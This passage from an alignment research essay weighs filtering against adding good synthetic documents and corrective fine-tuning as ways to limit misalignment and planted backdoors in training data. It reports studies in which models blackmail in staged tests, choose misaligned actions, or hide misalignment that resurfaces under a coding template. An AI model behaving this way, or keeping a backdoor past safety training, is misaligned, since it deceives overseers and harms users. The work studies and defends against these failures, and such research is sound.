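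This argument's weak point is that its numbers come from planted triggers. Nobody has shown that 250 accidental flaws of one kind produce a comparable effect in a dataset of millions. The hypothetical corner also requires a consistent error, a complete blind spot in the filter and no sound examples. Each is plausible alone, but how often all three coincide is unknown.

The pessimistic calculation also assumes a fixed base rate of 5%, which a developer can change. If the generator wrote one flawed example in 1,000, a filter for 10 million examples would need a recall of 97.6% instead of 99.955%. Lowering the base rate can almost exactly offset growth in the dataset. A lower base rate would not help with the hidden corner if the generator still made the same mistake there. The developer would then need a generator that makes mistakes in different places, or people to write examples for situations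 the generator handles badly.

Subliminal learning gives no reason to demand 99.9955% recall over 98.2%, because a more accurate filter does nothing about it at any dataset size.

### The case that accuracy is not the main lever

Adding good material may do more than removing bad material. Tice and colleagues tested both on the same kind of model and measured the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action before any later training.

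| Training text | Scenarios covered by synthetic documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents in which AI chooses badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents in which AI chooses well | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate of misaligned actions by 14 percentage points on the covered scenarios, and adding good documents lowered it by 36. Doing both worked about as well as adding the good documents alone. The advantage lasted through later training: when a prompt asked the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining kept most of the benefit. Average scores across seven tests of general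 ability fell by at most four percentage points.

However, the filter in this comparison was a list of keywords that removed nearly everything about AI, including accounts of AI systems behaving well. A filter that removed only the bad accounts might have done better. The researchers had also generated about 2,800 good documents for each covered scenario, so those questions were close to the training text. The fall on the other scenarios makes memorisation alone an unlikely explanation, but both sets of questions have the same two-option form.

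When OpenAI tried the documents on a model the size of its o4-mini, the effect was much weaker. It trained one copy on 230,000 good-choice documents, another on 230,000 bad-choice documents, and a third on neither. All three then received training in reasoning, with no safety training. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, they ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On more realistic conversations, the good-choice and bad-choice copies scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On agentic tasks, all three performed similarly on average. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

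This result undermines both the case for good documents and the case for prioritizing filtering. If a set made up entirely of bad choices does no lasting damage, a few bad documents in a good set should not either.

Kutasov and colleagues report a better outcome with other documents. After they trained a model on discussions of the constitution and stories about admirable AI characters, its blackmail rate in a staged test fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the improvement from the constitution documents survived reinforcement learning. Their documents describe a whole character and its reasons, whereas those of Tice and colleagues show a choice between two actions. Their reinforcement learning also focused on harmlessness, while OpenAI's included no safety training. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Their work on conversations also suggests that improving examples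 helps more than screening them, since the final rewrite of the advice conversations had a much larger effect than the judge that screened the honeypot transcripts.

This suggests that a developer with a limited budget may gain more from better examples than from raising the filter's recall from 98% to 99.9%. A filter is still necessary, because the good examples are also synthetic and the generator can get them wrong.

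### Whether later training repairs the damage or hides it

A developer can also correct a model after training it on flawed data. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment rate was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, reduced the rate to 0.5%.

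The recovery was less complete in broader tests. Every kind of bad behaviour became less common, but some were still above their original levels when corrective training ended. The model corrected with health advice also kept writing insecure code more often than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated examples may mainly suppress the spread of misconduct and leave more of the original fault in place.

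To test for hidden misalignment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. After 10,000 answers, the model gave almost no misaligned responses to the standard questions. When the prompt asked for the answer in a coding template, 0.41% of responses were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the template. GPT-4o without any finetuning gave no misaligned responses under the same template.

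Some damage was therefore hidden, but most was gone. In the team's single-stage mixtures, the rate under the template was 22–25% when insecure code made up between 20% and 90% of the examples. In the two-stage version, insecure code made up 6,000 of the 16,000 examples, or about 38%, and the rate was about sixty times lower. The sound examples helped much more when they came after the flawed ones than when they were mixed in with them.

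If correction reduces the harm by a factor of sixty at every dose, it raises the tolerated share from about 0.09% to about 5%. This calculation uses a limit of 0.1% under the coding template and a straight line from zero to the 20% dose. At a 5% base rate, the required recall falls from about 98.4% to almost nothing. The estimate rests on one model, one kind of flaw and a single prompt format that the researchers knew to test. It also assumes a constant factor, and the straight line may understate the harm at low doses.

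Later training can also weaken planted backdoors. When Souly and colleagues put all the planted examples at the start of fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success almost to zero. Examples that directly contradicted the planted behaviour worked much faster, and 100 of them brought the success rate below 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

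A developer has to know what a flaw is to write examples that contradict it. The corrective set can include good answers to the prompts of rejected examples, but for flaws the filter missed, the developer has only general good examples, which seem more likely to leave the original flaw in place. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompting can also leave misalignment that certain prompts trigger.

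Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training, which is much easier than certifying ten million examples. At three minutes each, a person could read a final set of 1,000 conversations in about 50 hours, and a second reader would catch some of what the first missed. But neither Wang and colleagues nor Dubiński and colleagues put their corrected models through reinforcement learning afterwards, the stage at which the missed cheats in *Countdown-Code* took effect.
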